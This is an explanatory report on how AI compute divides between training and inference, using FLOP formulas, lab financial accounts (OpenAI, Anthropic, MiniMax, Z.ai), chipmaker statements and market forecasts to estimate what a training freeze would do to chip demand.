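# How AI compute divides between training and inference, and what a training freeze would do to chip demand

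## What counts as training, what counts as inference, and how is each measured?

Systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that predict text using a network of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A model processes text in tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. Training is computation that sets or changes the parameters. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, and inference for users and customers is called serving. Both run on accelerators, chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

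How these chips are divided between training and inference affects how many more the world will buy and how much a training freeze would reduce that demand. A training freeze is a halt on training new frontier models while existing models stay in use. It would remove little demand if nearly all chips serve users, but a lot if most are used to develop the next model. The share used for training depends on whether "training" is defined narrowly or broadly, and on the unit of measurement.

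### One model, from experiment to daily use

R&D compute includes the final training run, which produces the model a lab releases, and the work that comes before it. Researchers first run small and medium-scale experiments to find out which designs and data work. They also generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes to train another, and train models that they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) object to the common division of compute into training and inference because it hides this exploration. Epoch AI, the research institute that published their analysis, estimates that final runs made up about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on R&D compute in 2024.

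The final run starts with pretraining, in which the model reads trillions of tokens. After each batch, the training software adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more likely. Post-training follows, and combines fine-tuning on worked examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at tasks and the software adjusts it toward those that score well. Serving begins after release and continues until the lab retires the model.

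Reinforcement learning blurs the line between training and inference. While the model generates its attempts, its parameters don't change, and the chips do the same work as when serving a customer. The same is true when a lab generates synthetic data or its researchers give work to its own models. The sensible convention is to classify compute by purpose, counting inference that feeds development as R&D compute. "Training versus inference" and "R&D versus serving" are therefore different ways of dividing the same chips. A frontier lab (one of the few developers that train the most capable and compute-hungry models) could truthfully report that 70% of its chip time goes to inference and that 70% goes to R&D, because some inference is also R&D.

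### Counting operations

The most basic measure of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the standard approximations of 6 FLOPs per parameter for each training token and 2 per parameter for each inference token. Inference takes 2 because, in the forward pass, the chip multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) therefore counts a training step as three forward passes.

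Write N for the number of parameters, D for the training tokens and T for the tokens served, both those the model reads and those it writes. Then:

training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

serving operations ≈ 2 × N × T

Set the two equal and N drops out, leaving T = 3D. Serving overtakes the final run once the model has handled three tokens for every token it learned from, whatever its size. (Many current models use only some of their parameters on any one token. For those, N means the active parameters.)

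Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for its Llama 3 models, takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 operations. Serving it takes 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so serving matches the training total after 45 trillion tokens. A service that handles a trillion tokens a day reaches that point in a month and a half, while one that handles 100 billion a day takes about fifteen months.

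This break-even point compares serving with the final training run alone. If that run used only a tenth of the operations that went into R&D, serving would have to reach 450 trillion tokens before it used more operations than all of R&D.

The formulas also leave out the extra work of looking back over a long text, which *Scale or Reason?* includes by counting prompt and answer lengths. A model may also make more than one attempt at a user's question. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) counts k attempts as 2 × N × k operations per token served. Reinforcement learning needs both formulas, since each token takes 2N operations to generate and another 6N to learn from. By that count, inference makes up a quarter of the operations, or more if the lab discards many attempts.

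Training and inference compute are not independent, because labs choose N and D with serving in mind. The "Chinchilla" rule, which DeepMind researchers published in 2022, gets the most quality from a fixed amount of training compute by using around 20 training tokens per parameter. A smaller model can reach the same quality if it trains on more data, and it then needs less compute for each token served. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) treats this as a simple trade in which the lab spends extra compute once, in training, and recovers it through savings on each token. In one case that Sardana and colleagues work out, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data cuts total operations by 28%. The 100-billion-parameter model above has 150 training tokens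 per parameter, well above the Chinchilla ratio. Labs therefore spend some training compute only because they expect to serve many tokens.

### From operations to chips, dollars and watts

Outsiders can see chips, money and electricity at various points along a supply chain, but not a lab's operations. A company such as Nvidia designs the accelerator, and a foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactures it. The dominant foundry is Taiwan's TSMC. A memory maker such as SK Hynix supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor in the same package. A cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google buys the chips and installs them in data centers, and a utility or a dedicated plant supplies the power. Spending on long-lived assets like these is called capital expenditure, or capex. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute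 (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock of AI compute at the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, on capex of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. The lab usually rents its computing capacity. It may sign for several years, sometimes under a take-or-pay contract, which obliges it to pay whether or not it uses the capacity. These roles are also starting to mix. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that banks and the investment firm Blackstone will fund a new company that buys Broadcom chips and leases them to Anthropic, and that Broadcom will absorb losses if Anthropic defaults.

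Training and inference differ in the first conversion, from operations to chip-hours, because they typically achieve different utilization. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* defines utilization as the operations a model logically requires, divided by the most the chip could have performed in the same time. Sardana and colleagues cite 40–60% for training and as little as 1% for inference. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass, at close to training efficiency. But it writes its answer one token at a time, and at every step most of the chip's arithmetic units wait while the chip fetches the parameters from memory. Operators raise utilization by processing many users' requests together. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models the resulting tradeoff, in which cheaper tokens arrive more slowly. Inference therefore has no single utilization figure, since utilization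 depends partly on how fast a company wants its product to respond.

Sardana and colleagues assume 50% utilization for training and for reading prompts, 1% for writing output, and an average request of 70 tokens in and 215 out. Under those assumptions, serving in the worked example uses as many chip-hours as the final run after about 1.2 trillion tokens, rather than 45 trillion. The 1% figure goes back to a 2022 paper and is probably too low for a busy service. At 10%, serving matches the final run after about 11 trillion tokens, and a workload of long prompts and short answers would push that number back up toward 45 trillion.

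Reinforcement learning shifts in the same direction. Generating the attempts takes a quarter of the operations, but more than 60% of the chip time if generation runs at 10% utilization and learning at 50%. Denain and Wu allow for this by assuming lower utilization for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, though their figures are imprecise, at 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix.

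Measuring compute in dollars also requires the price of a chip-hour. Denain and Wu divide the number of operations by the chip's peak speed times its utilization to get chip-hours, then multiply by the hourly rental price. Their ranges for pretraining are 15–35% utilization and $1.50–$3.00 an hour, which put the cost of the example's 9 × 10^24 operations between $11 million and $51 million. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) assumes chips that sustain 300 trillion operations a second and cost $10,000 a year, which gives about $9 million. The highest of these estimates is more than five times the lowest, even though they are all for the same model.

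The price of an operation also differs between uses. Labs can compress a model from 16-bit numbers to 8- or 4-bit ones and serve it on cheaper hardware. Experiments waste chip time on failed jobs, debugging and waiting, so a final run's share of R&D spending is probably lower than its share of R&D operations.

Analysts prefer to measure whole fleets by capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the H100-equivalent (H100e), which rates every chip by its peak speed on 8-bit numbers relative to the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. This measures theoretical peak performance and leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal when a model is generating text.

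Power capacity is easier to find out because labs and builders often announce it in gigawatts, but the figure may cover only the computing equipment or the whole facility, including cooling. Epoch AI allows for the whole facility using 1.1 to 1.7 times as much power as the computing equipment. Computing capacity per megawatt also varies by chip, and Amazon's Trainium2 delivers roughly a quarter less H100e per megawatt than the other chips in Anthropic's fleet. According to an OpenAI memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute that year. Epoch AI offers several possible explanations, including cheaper chips and growth late in the year, but doesn't settle on one.

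Chip revenue, the measure investors watch most closely, is what buyers spend on new chips in a given period, including the designer's margin. A large fleet of three-year-old chips that serves users around the clock adds nothing to this year's chip revenue. So training or inference can take a small share of the world's chip-hours and still account for a large share of new orders.

### Where company accounts put it

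Financial accounts are the best public evidence on how labs divide their compute, though they weren't designed to show this. An income statement sorts costs by purpose. Cost of revenue covers delivering what the company sells, which for a lab is mostly serving models, while the cost of developing them goes under research and development. TechSpot interprets OpenAI's accounts this way, but qualifies both parts with "likely".

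The R&D and cost of revenue lines both include more than compute, however. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives audited 2024 figures of $7.81 billion for R&D and $2.65 billion for cost of revenue, while Epoch AI's estimates for compute alone are $5 billion and $1.8 billion. Salaries and stock awards presumably explain much of the gap. Timing also complicates the figures, because the reports Epoch AI used included $1 billion of research compute that OpenAI had spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years and doubled the amount.

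Free users bring in no subscription revenue, so a company can treat the cost of serving them as a cost of winning customers. In replies to a forum comment by simonw, someone who runs an inference company wrote that free usage usually goes under sales and marketing, and another commenter had seen firms charge part of it to R&D when the usage data helped development. These comments are thin evidence, but OpenAI's accounts are consistent with them. *OpenAI, adding it up*, by the newsletter writer capefearadvisors, divides the $17.2 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025 into $10.59 billion under R&D, $6.05 billion under cost of revenue and $527 million under sales and marketing. The sales and marketing item may well be inference for free users, though we can't confirm that from the heading alone. Cost of revenue may therefore understate total spending on inference.

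When cloud companies sell access to a lab's models on their own platforms, the compute used to serve those customers can be missing from the lab's accounts. Anthropic pays for the compute behind these sales and records all the revenue. Until 2026, OpenAI instead took 20% of the revenue, and Microsoft paid for the compute. The same kind of serving therefore counts as Anthropic's compute but not as OpenAI's, and Epoch AI thinks this accounting choice could change its estimates by 10–25%.

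Anthropic's filing for its 2026 stock market listing reports "compute and infrastructure" separately from personnel, so its compute figures exclude salaries. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the filing also divides compute spending for the first half of the year between R&D and serving customers. Outsiders have had to estimate that split for OpenAI.

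## How do the leading labs divide their compute?

Usable figures exist for four companies: OpenAI, Anthropic and two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. All four have spent more on R&D compute than on serving, though one estimate for OpenAI in 2025 has the two roughly equal. Final training runs take between a tenth and a quarter of R&D compute at the three companies for which Epoch AI has estimates.

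| Lab | Period | R&D compute | Serving | Serving's share | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0bn | $1.8bn | 26% | Investor documents, last quarter projected |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $10.6bn | $6.1–6.6bn | 36–38% | Payments to Microsoft in audited accounts |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1bn | $2.7bn | 40% | Press reports of company projections |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | about $6.5bn | about $2.4bn | 27% | Prospectus, by way of press reports |
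| MiniMax | First nine months of 2025 | $142m | $38m | 21% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183m | $9m | 5% | Listing documents |

Serving's share is serving spending divided by the sum of the two columns. All the rows measure dollars, not operations or chips.

### OpenAI

The 2024 figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors that September, which The Information and The New York Times reported. The documents put training at $3 billion, inference at $1.8 billion and research at $1 billion. Epoch AI doubled the research figure because OpenAI had spread that cost over several years. It also combined research and training as R&D because it couldn't tell how OpenAI separated them. The doubling hardly affects the split. Without it, R&D would take 69% of the total instead of 74%, and if OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, R&D would take 77%. Since OpenAI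 owned few chips in 2024, its cloud bills cover nearly all the compute it used.

A bigger weakness is that the documents predate the end of the year, so the last quarter is a projection. Epoch AI compared the total with OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion and its known losses, and found that compute spending of around $6 billion would fit. It also noted that $1.8 billion of inference spending implies a plausible margin of about 50%. That second check is loose, because margins of 30% or 70% would also have been plausible, and they imply inference spending of $2.6 billion and $1.1 billion respectively. OpenAI's audited figures for 2024 are stronger support. They include more than compute, but the ratio of R&D expense to cost of revenue is 75 to 25, almost exactly the same as Epoch AI's.

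OpenAI's leaked audited accounts for 2025 show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about half of which went to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors. The accounts don't divide compute into training and inference, but the payments to Microsoft were probably mostly for compute. OpenAI booked 62% of those payments under R&D, 35% under cost of revenue and 3% under sales and marketing. Counting cost of revenue as serving, and sales and marketing as inference for free users, puts serving at 38% of the payments.

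Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is closer to an even split. Part of the difference could come from OpenAI's other suppliers, which the Microsoft payments don't cover. By both figures, serving's share was well above the 26% it had in 2024. Based on the Microsoft payments, serving costs rose about 3.4 times in a year, nearly as fast as revenue, while R&D compute roughly doubled.

A comparable split for 2026 probably won't be available until OpenAI's own stock market listing, which investors now expect next year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

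### Anthropic

Anthropic is the first large frontier lab to report its compute spending in a prospectus. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, with results up to the end of June, and added the third quarter a week later in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

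The prospectus total of $7.33 billion for 2025 fits the quarterly pattern. Sacra, which researches private companies, gives $4.381 billion for the first nine months. That leaves $2.95 billion for the last quarter, between the $2.05 billion of the quarter before and the $3.39 billion of the quarter after. The quarterly figures in the table below come from subtraction and from the revenue-to-compute ratios that Parekh and Sacra report.

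| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | $0.38bn | $0.94bn | $2.51 |
| Q2 2025 | $0.79bn | $1.39bn | $1.77 |
| Q3 2025 | $1.38bn | $2.05bn | $1.48 |
| Q4 2025 | about $2.1bn | about $2.9bn | about $1.40 |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $3.39bn | $0.72 |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $5.56bn | $0.48 |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $9.86bn | $0.58 |

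Press reports differ on how the $8.945 billion divides between R&D and serving. Downing puts serving at less than a third. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and another $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for R&D. Those figures can't both be compute, because they total $12.1 billion, about a third more than Anthropic's whole compute bill, and the R&D figure alone exceeds that bill.

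The $9.7 billion is most likely Anthropic's entire R&D expense, including salaries and stock awards, and the "computing" label a mistake. The rest of the income statement fits this reading. Revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million imply operating expenses of about $17.0 billion. Subtracting $2.4 billion for serving and $9.7 billion for R&D leaves $4.9 billion for sales and administration, a reasonable amount for a company growing this fast. The $2.4 billion serving cost is 27% of the compute bill, which agrees with Downing, and implies a gross margin of 85%, which matches the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*.

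On this reading, about $6.5 billion of compute, give or take a few hundred million dollars, was not used to serve paying customers. Nearly all of it presumably went to R&D. Cost of revenue may include items such as customer support, in which case compute for paying customers came to less than $2.4 billion. Some of the $6.5 billion may have served free users. If free use took 3% of compute, as OpenAI's sales and marketing item suggests, the share used for serving would rise from 27% to 30%.

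#### Checking the earlier estimate for 2025

The prospectus also allows a rare check on an outside estimate. Epoch AI had worked out Anthropic's 2025 split from figures The Information reported that December. The Information put the cost of training models at $4.1 billion, which Epoch AI took to be all R&D compute. It also reported a gross margin of 40% on projected revenue of $4.5 billion, so serving would have cost the other 60%, or $2.7 billion. The total of $6.8 billion is 7% below the $7.33 billion in the prospectus.

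Epoch AI's figure for Anthropic's total expenses was much further off. It added a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue and got $9.7 billion. Almazora (2026) reports in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* that the operating loss was more than $8 billion, which implies expenses above $12.6 billion. The two losses aren't the same measure, because Epoch AI used EBITDA, which excludes depreciation, amortization and often stock awards. The error affected Epoch AI's estimate of staff spending, which was total expenses minus compute, but not its compute estimate, which didn't depend on the loss.

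#### A falling share for serving

Serving has taken a shrinking share of Anthropic's compute spending. Kahn reports that cost of revenue rose 135% in a year, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025, or 44% of compute spending. Epoch AI's figure of $2.7 billion for serving would be 37% of the prospectus's compute total for all of 2025. By the first half of 2026, the share was 27%.

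Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold over that year, so customers were not using Claude less. Revenue per dollar spent on serving customers rose from $1.14 in the first half of 2025 to about $6.80 in the first half of 2026. Spending on R&D compute meanwhile grew fivefold, from $1.3 billion to $6.5 billion. A lab can serve many more tokens while spending a smaller share of its money on serving, if each token gets cheaper to produce and the lab puts the extra revenue into research.

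OpenAI's split moved the other way between 2024 and 2025, so the two labs' accounts don't support a general claim that frontier labs are shifting their own budgets from R&D to serving.

#### The third quarter of 2026

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure then jumped to $9.863 billion in the third quarter, according to Sacra, citing the amended filing. Dina puts that at 58% of revenue, up from 48% in the second quarter. Anthropic explained that $5.0 billion of the compute came under short-term commitments, which cost it "significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year deals (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The $5.0 billion is more than the entire $4.3 billion increase over the second quarter.

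Part of the jump therefore came from a higher price for compute, and the number of chips Anthropic used grew less than its spending, which rose 78%. Lower prices for customers had a much smaller effect on the ratio of compute spending to revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the two quarters by about $600 million. Without them, compute would still have come to about 56% of revenue.

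The split depends on what Anthropic used the short-term compute for. If serving cost the same 15% of revenue as in the first half, it took $2.5 billion, a quarter of the total. If Anthropic rented all $5.0 billion of short-term capacity to keep up with customers, serving took at least half. Sacra cautions that the ratio of revenue to compute covers more than serving, so it can't determine the split. The third-quarter statements are also unaudited.

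### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai published detailed accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their figures are better documented than OpenAI's, but both labs earn far less. According to Epoch AI's tables, MiniMax had revenue of $53 million in the first nine months of 2025, and Z.ai had $27 million in the first half. With so few paying customers, they need little compute for inference, so R&D takes most of their compute, 79% at MiniMax and 95% at Z.ai.

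Both companies also publish most of their models, so other firms can run them on their own chips. The cost of that inference won't appear in the developer's accounts. The low serving shares therefore understate the total inference run on these models.

### How much of R&D is the final training run?

A freeze could cover all R&D or only the final training runs that produce new models, so the share of compute that goes to final runs matters. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of R&D compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. R&D was 74% of OpenAI's compute spending, so final runs were about 7% of its total.

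Denain and Wu took R&D spending from the company accounts but had to estimate the cost of final training runs model by model. Labs release models some time after paying for them, so Denain and Wu compared each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later. For OpenAI, they compared spending in 2024 with releases from April 2024 to March 2025. For MiniMax, they compared spending from October 2024 to September 2025 with releases in 2025, and for Z.ai, spending from July 2024 to June 2025 with releases from October 2024 to September 2025.

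The estimate includes pretraining and post-training. If a company released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, the estimate counts the base model's training only once.

#### OpenAI's final runs

Nearly all of the uncertainty about OpenAI comes from one model, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster that trained it than about the number of operations, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) by the training time (90 to 165 days) and the price ($1.50 to $3 per chip-hour). It based the cluster size partly on satellite images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona.

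The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about $130 million if all three inputs are at the bottom of their ranges, and about $1.2 billion if all three are at the top. The middle of that range, around $390 million, would be most of the roughly $480 million that Epoch AI attributes to all of OpenAI's final runs. Even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5 would be 24% of R&D compute.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of operations used in training and converted it to a cost. It estimated that GPT-4o took 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations, which would cost between $22 million and $112 million at 25% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour. It assumed that training the first reasoning models, o1 and o3, took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on. This was reasonable for 2024, when large-scale reinforcement learning was new, but final training runs could now take a larger share of compute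 at labs that have since expanded it.

#### MiniMax and Z.ai's final runs

For the Chinese companies, Denain and Wu converted operations to dollars using the ranges of utilization and price described earlier. They drew values from those ranges 50,000 times to see how much the result could vary. In each draw they applied the same utilization and price to every model, because they assumed both depend on the hardware and market of the period. This is cautious, because with separate values for each model the errors would have partly cancelled and made the result look more precise than it is.

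MiniMax's 22.6% depends heavily on the video generator Hailuo 02. The company disclosed too little about it, so Denain and Wu guessed a training cost of $18 million, with a range of $5 million to $51 million. Leaving out the Hailuo models lowers the share to 12.2%, close to the other two companies' shares. That figure is a little too low, because MiniMax's R&D total still includes whatever it spent developing those models.

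One of the periods also seems to be wrong. Denain and Wu give MiniMax's R&D compute as $141 million for the twelve months to September 2025, while Epoch AI's other table gives $142 million for only the last nine of those months. If $142 million does cover nine months, a full year at the same rate would come to $189 million, and the final-run share would fall from 22.6% to about 17%.

The estimate for Z.ai is sensitive to the one-quarter lag. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute over the twelve months, $183 million of it in the second half. A longer lag would compare the same models with earlier, much lower spending, which would raise the final-run share. However, the $216 million covers only fees to outside compute providers. Z.ai also uses some hardware that it owns or leases, and including it would lower the share.

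#### Why followers might differ

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to devote more of their R&D compute to final runs. A follower can avoid many of the experiments the leader ran by reading papers, studying competitors' models or training on their output. MiniMax's larger share fits this expectation, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models, a practice called distillation. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question, and without Hailuo, even MiniMax's share no longer looks unusual.

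The finding that final runs are a minority of R&D spending is much more certain than any of the three percentages. It holds under all the adjustments above, at companies whose R&D compute budgets ranged from about $140 million to $5 billion. One weakness is that the OpenAI figure is from 2024 and none of the three is from 2026. If Anthropic's final runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of its R&D compute in the first half of 2026, they cost between $0.6 billion and $1.5 billion, or 7–16% of its compute bill. This range is extrapolated from other companies, and Anthropic's actual share could fall outside it.

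### What the accounts leave out

The largest known gap is the inference Microsoft paid for when it ran OpenAI's models in its Copilot products and on its Azure cloud. Epoch AI thinks this inference was significant in 2024 but probably smaller than OpenAI's own, because OpenAI's products reportedly brought in more revenue than Microsoft's versions of them.

Epoch AI allows 10–25% for compute hosted by cloud partners. Adding this to OpenAI's 2024 total would raise serving's share from 26% to between 33% and 41%. Adding it to the 2025 payments to Microsoft, with the sales and marketing item counted as serving, would raise the share from 38% to between 44% and 51%. At the top of that range, OpenAI's models used about as much compute for serving in 2025 as for R&D, even though OpenAI's own spending still leaned toward R&D.

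This gap is smaller for Anthropic, which pays for such compute itself. Comparing the two labs' own accounts therefore makes OpenAI look more devoted to R&D than it was. Free users probably also matter less at Anthropic. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by usage, whereas ChatGPT has a very large free audience.

The suppliers' accounts don't fill these gaps. capefearadvisors looked for Anthropic's purchases in its suppliers' filings and found the two biggest arrangements, for up to a million of Google's chips and for close to $100 billion of Amazon's Trainium capacity, only as part of larger totals, such as Google's cloud backlog. Even a separate revenue figure wouldn't show what Anthropic used the chips for.

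Google and Meta are missing from this comparison because their published accounts report data center spending for the company as a whole. That spending also covers search, advertising and video, as well as capacity that Google rents to other labs, including Anthropic. Serving may take a larger share of AI compute at Google and Meta than at OpenAI or Anthropic, because both companies put AI into free products with billions of users. But they may also spend so heavily on research that the share is no higher.

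## What share of the world's AI compute goes to training?

At the end of 2025, R&D at five frontier labs used roughly a fifth to a quarter of the AI compute operating worldwide, and their final training runs used about 2–6%. Those figures come from adding up the chips the labs use. Analysts who split the whole market between training and inference have put training's 2025 share at about 41% to just over half. Both sets of estimates could be right, because many companies outside the frontier labs also train models, and nobody has good data on how much compute they use for it.

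### Nvidia's 40%

The best-known figure from a chipmaker dates from February 21, 2024, when Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, estimated on an earnings call that inference had brought in about 40% of data center revenue over the past year, according to Rev's *Nvidia Q4 2023 Earnings Conference Call Transcript* (2024). Data center revenue for that fiscal year was $47.5 billion, so inference would have brought in about $19 billion.

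The other 60% may not all have come from training, since Kress named data processing and other accelerated software as further uses of the same products. Data center revenue also includes networking equipment, which was selling at a rate of more than $13 billion a year by the last quarter, and Kress didn't explain how Nvidia had divided that between training and inference. Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2024 Results* mentions training and inference together and gives no split.

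Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked on the call how solid the measurement was, since customers use some of the same GPUs for both training and inference. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, replied that the estimate was "probably understated". He then described how recommender systems, which choose the posts, products and videos people see online, had moved from ordinary processors to GPUs, but he didn't explain how Nvidia made the estimate. Nvidia would have struggled to measure the split directly, because large cloud companies accounted for more than half of its data center revenue that quarter, and they rent many of their chips to other companies.

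Nvidia also has an interest in reporting a high figure for inference. A large inference business suggests that demand for its chips will outlast the rush to train new models, and many of its competitors sell chips designed for inference. The figure covers only Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold a little over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total, with Google's and Amazon's chips making up much of the rest.

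Newer statements from the company are less specific. Nvidia's (2026) conference material describes AI as once "defined by training" and now defined by inference, a slogan rather than a measurement. The Information (2026) reported in June that Nvidia's share of the market for inference chips appears to be rising, but that compares Nvidia with other sellers and doesn't measure how much of its own revenue comes from inference. Nvidia's inference revenue has almost certainly grown a great deal, whatever its percentage of the total. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives data center revenue of $75 billion for the quarter Nvidia reported in May. If inference were still 40% of that, it would have brought in $30 billion in three months.

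### Where "two-thirds inference" comes from

The consulting firm Deloitte predicts that inference will account for about two-thirds of all AI compute in 2026, up from a third in 2023 and half in 2025. The only source it cites for these numbers is *Scaling AI without breaking the grid* (2025), a World Economic Forum opinion article by Rodrigo Liang. Liang is the chief executive of SambaNova, which Deloitte lists among the companies with inference-optimized chips.

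Liang wrote that training outweighed inference by about 2 to 1 in 2023, and that there was an "emerging consensus" that the two would be roughly equal in 2025. He offered no data and didn't say who belonged to the consensus. He predicted that inference would become dominant by a widening margin in 2026, but gave no number. Deloitte added the two-thirds figure itself and doesn't explain how it arrived at it. Extending a straight line through Liang's two points would put inference at 58% in 2026.

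The unit also changed, from Liang's "workloads", which could mean jobs, chip-hours or operations, to Deloitte's "compute". Deloitte repeats an Nvidia estimate that post-training takes, in aggregate, 30 times as much compute as training the original model, but doesn't say whether it counts post-training as training or inference. If post-training is on that scale and counts as training, it's hard to see why training's share should fall to a third so quickly.

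In November 2026, *Inference drives two-thirds of AI workloads, changing chip deployment* (Knight, 2026) quoted Cameron McCaskill, head of sales at the inference-chip company Positron AI, who also put inference at about two-thirds of workloads. McCaskill gave no source, and he put training's share in 2023 at 85%, while Liang put it at about 67%. The public evidence for the two-thirds figure consists of an unexplained projection by a consulting firm and remarks by two executives whose companies sell inference hardware, though the figure may still turn out to be close to the truth.

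### Estimates from spending, servers and power

Futurum Group, a technology research firm, has the most precise-looking numbers. *Inference Climbs to 71.7% of AI Platforms Infrastructure Spend by 2030* (2026) puts 2025 spending at $16.3 billion (41.4%) for training and $23.1 billion (58.6%) for "managed inference". Training's share was 73.9% in 2022. Futurum estimates that inference drew level with training in 2024 and overtook it in 2025, and forecasts that training's share will fall to 28.3% in 2030.

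These shares describe one segment of the market for AI platforms, worth $39.4 billion in all, not the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $14.7 billion on R&D compute in 2025. If Futurum's segment included that spending, everyone else would have spent less than $2 billion on training. The segment more plausibly covers services that businesses buy from cloud platforms, and those businesses are more likely to run models than train them. Futurum sells the full report and does marketing work for technology companies, but it has no obvious stake in whether training or inference has the larger share.

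The market research firm TrendForce (2026) describes the server market of 2024 and 2025 as centered on training large language models, and says inference is now raising demand for general-purpose servers too. A count of AI accelerators misses the inference that runs on those servers. TrendForce also forecasts that the combined computing power of the five largest North American cloud companies will grow in 2026 by more than 56% for training and about 122% for inference (EMSNow, 2026).

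TrendForce's growth rates don't give inference's share without a known starting point, but they can be used to check Deloitte's figures. If the five companies had divided their compute evenly in 2025, TrendForce's rates would put inference at 59% in 2026. To reach two-thirds, inference would have needed to start the year at 58%. Deloitte's move from half to two-thirds in one year is therefore faster than TrendForce's forecast implies, at least for these companies.

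TrendForce also expects "high-end AI training servers" to lead the market in 2026, at about 55%. That is the share for a type of machine, and customers also run inference on those machines, so it doesn't measure training's share of compute. Deloitte expects sales of inference-optimized chips to exceed $50 billion in 2026, compared with $200 billion or more for powerful general AI chips. If two-thirds of compute is inference and only about a fifth of chip spending goes to specialized inference chips, much of that inference must run on chips that can also train models.

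*The future AI workload*, from the consulting firm McKinsey, measures electricity and is the only estimate here with training still ahead in 2025. It attributes 23.1 gigawatts of global data center demand that year to AI training and 20.9 gigawatts to inference, so training has just over half. For 2030 it projects 62.2 gigawatts for training and 93.3 for inference, which would leave training with 40%. At steady growth rates, the two would be about level in 2026. The numbers come from McKinsey's own demand model, and the published summary doesn't describe how the model separates training sites from inference sites.

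The crossover date also varies by country. IDC (2026) predicts that inference spending in Japan's AI server market will pass training spending by 2027, two years after Futurum's date for its global segment.

### How much compute the frontier labs have

Another approach starts with the companies that do the most expensive training. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the total compute, owned or rented, that five labs were using for R&D and inference at the end of 2025.

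| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (median, H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.13 million H100e. Adding medians isn't strictly correct, but the error this introduces is small compared with the uncertainty in the individual estimates. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the total is probably between 5 million and 7.5 million.

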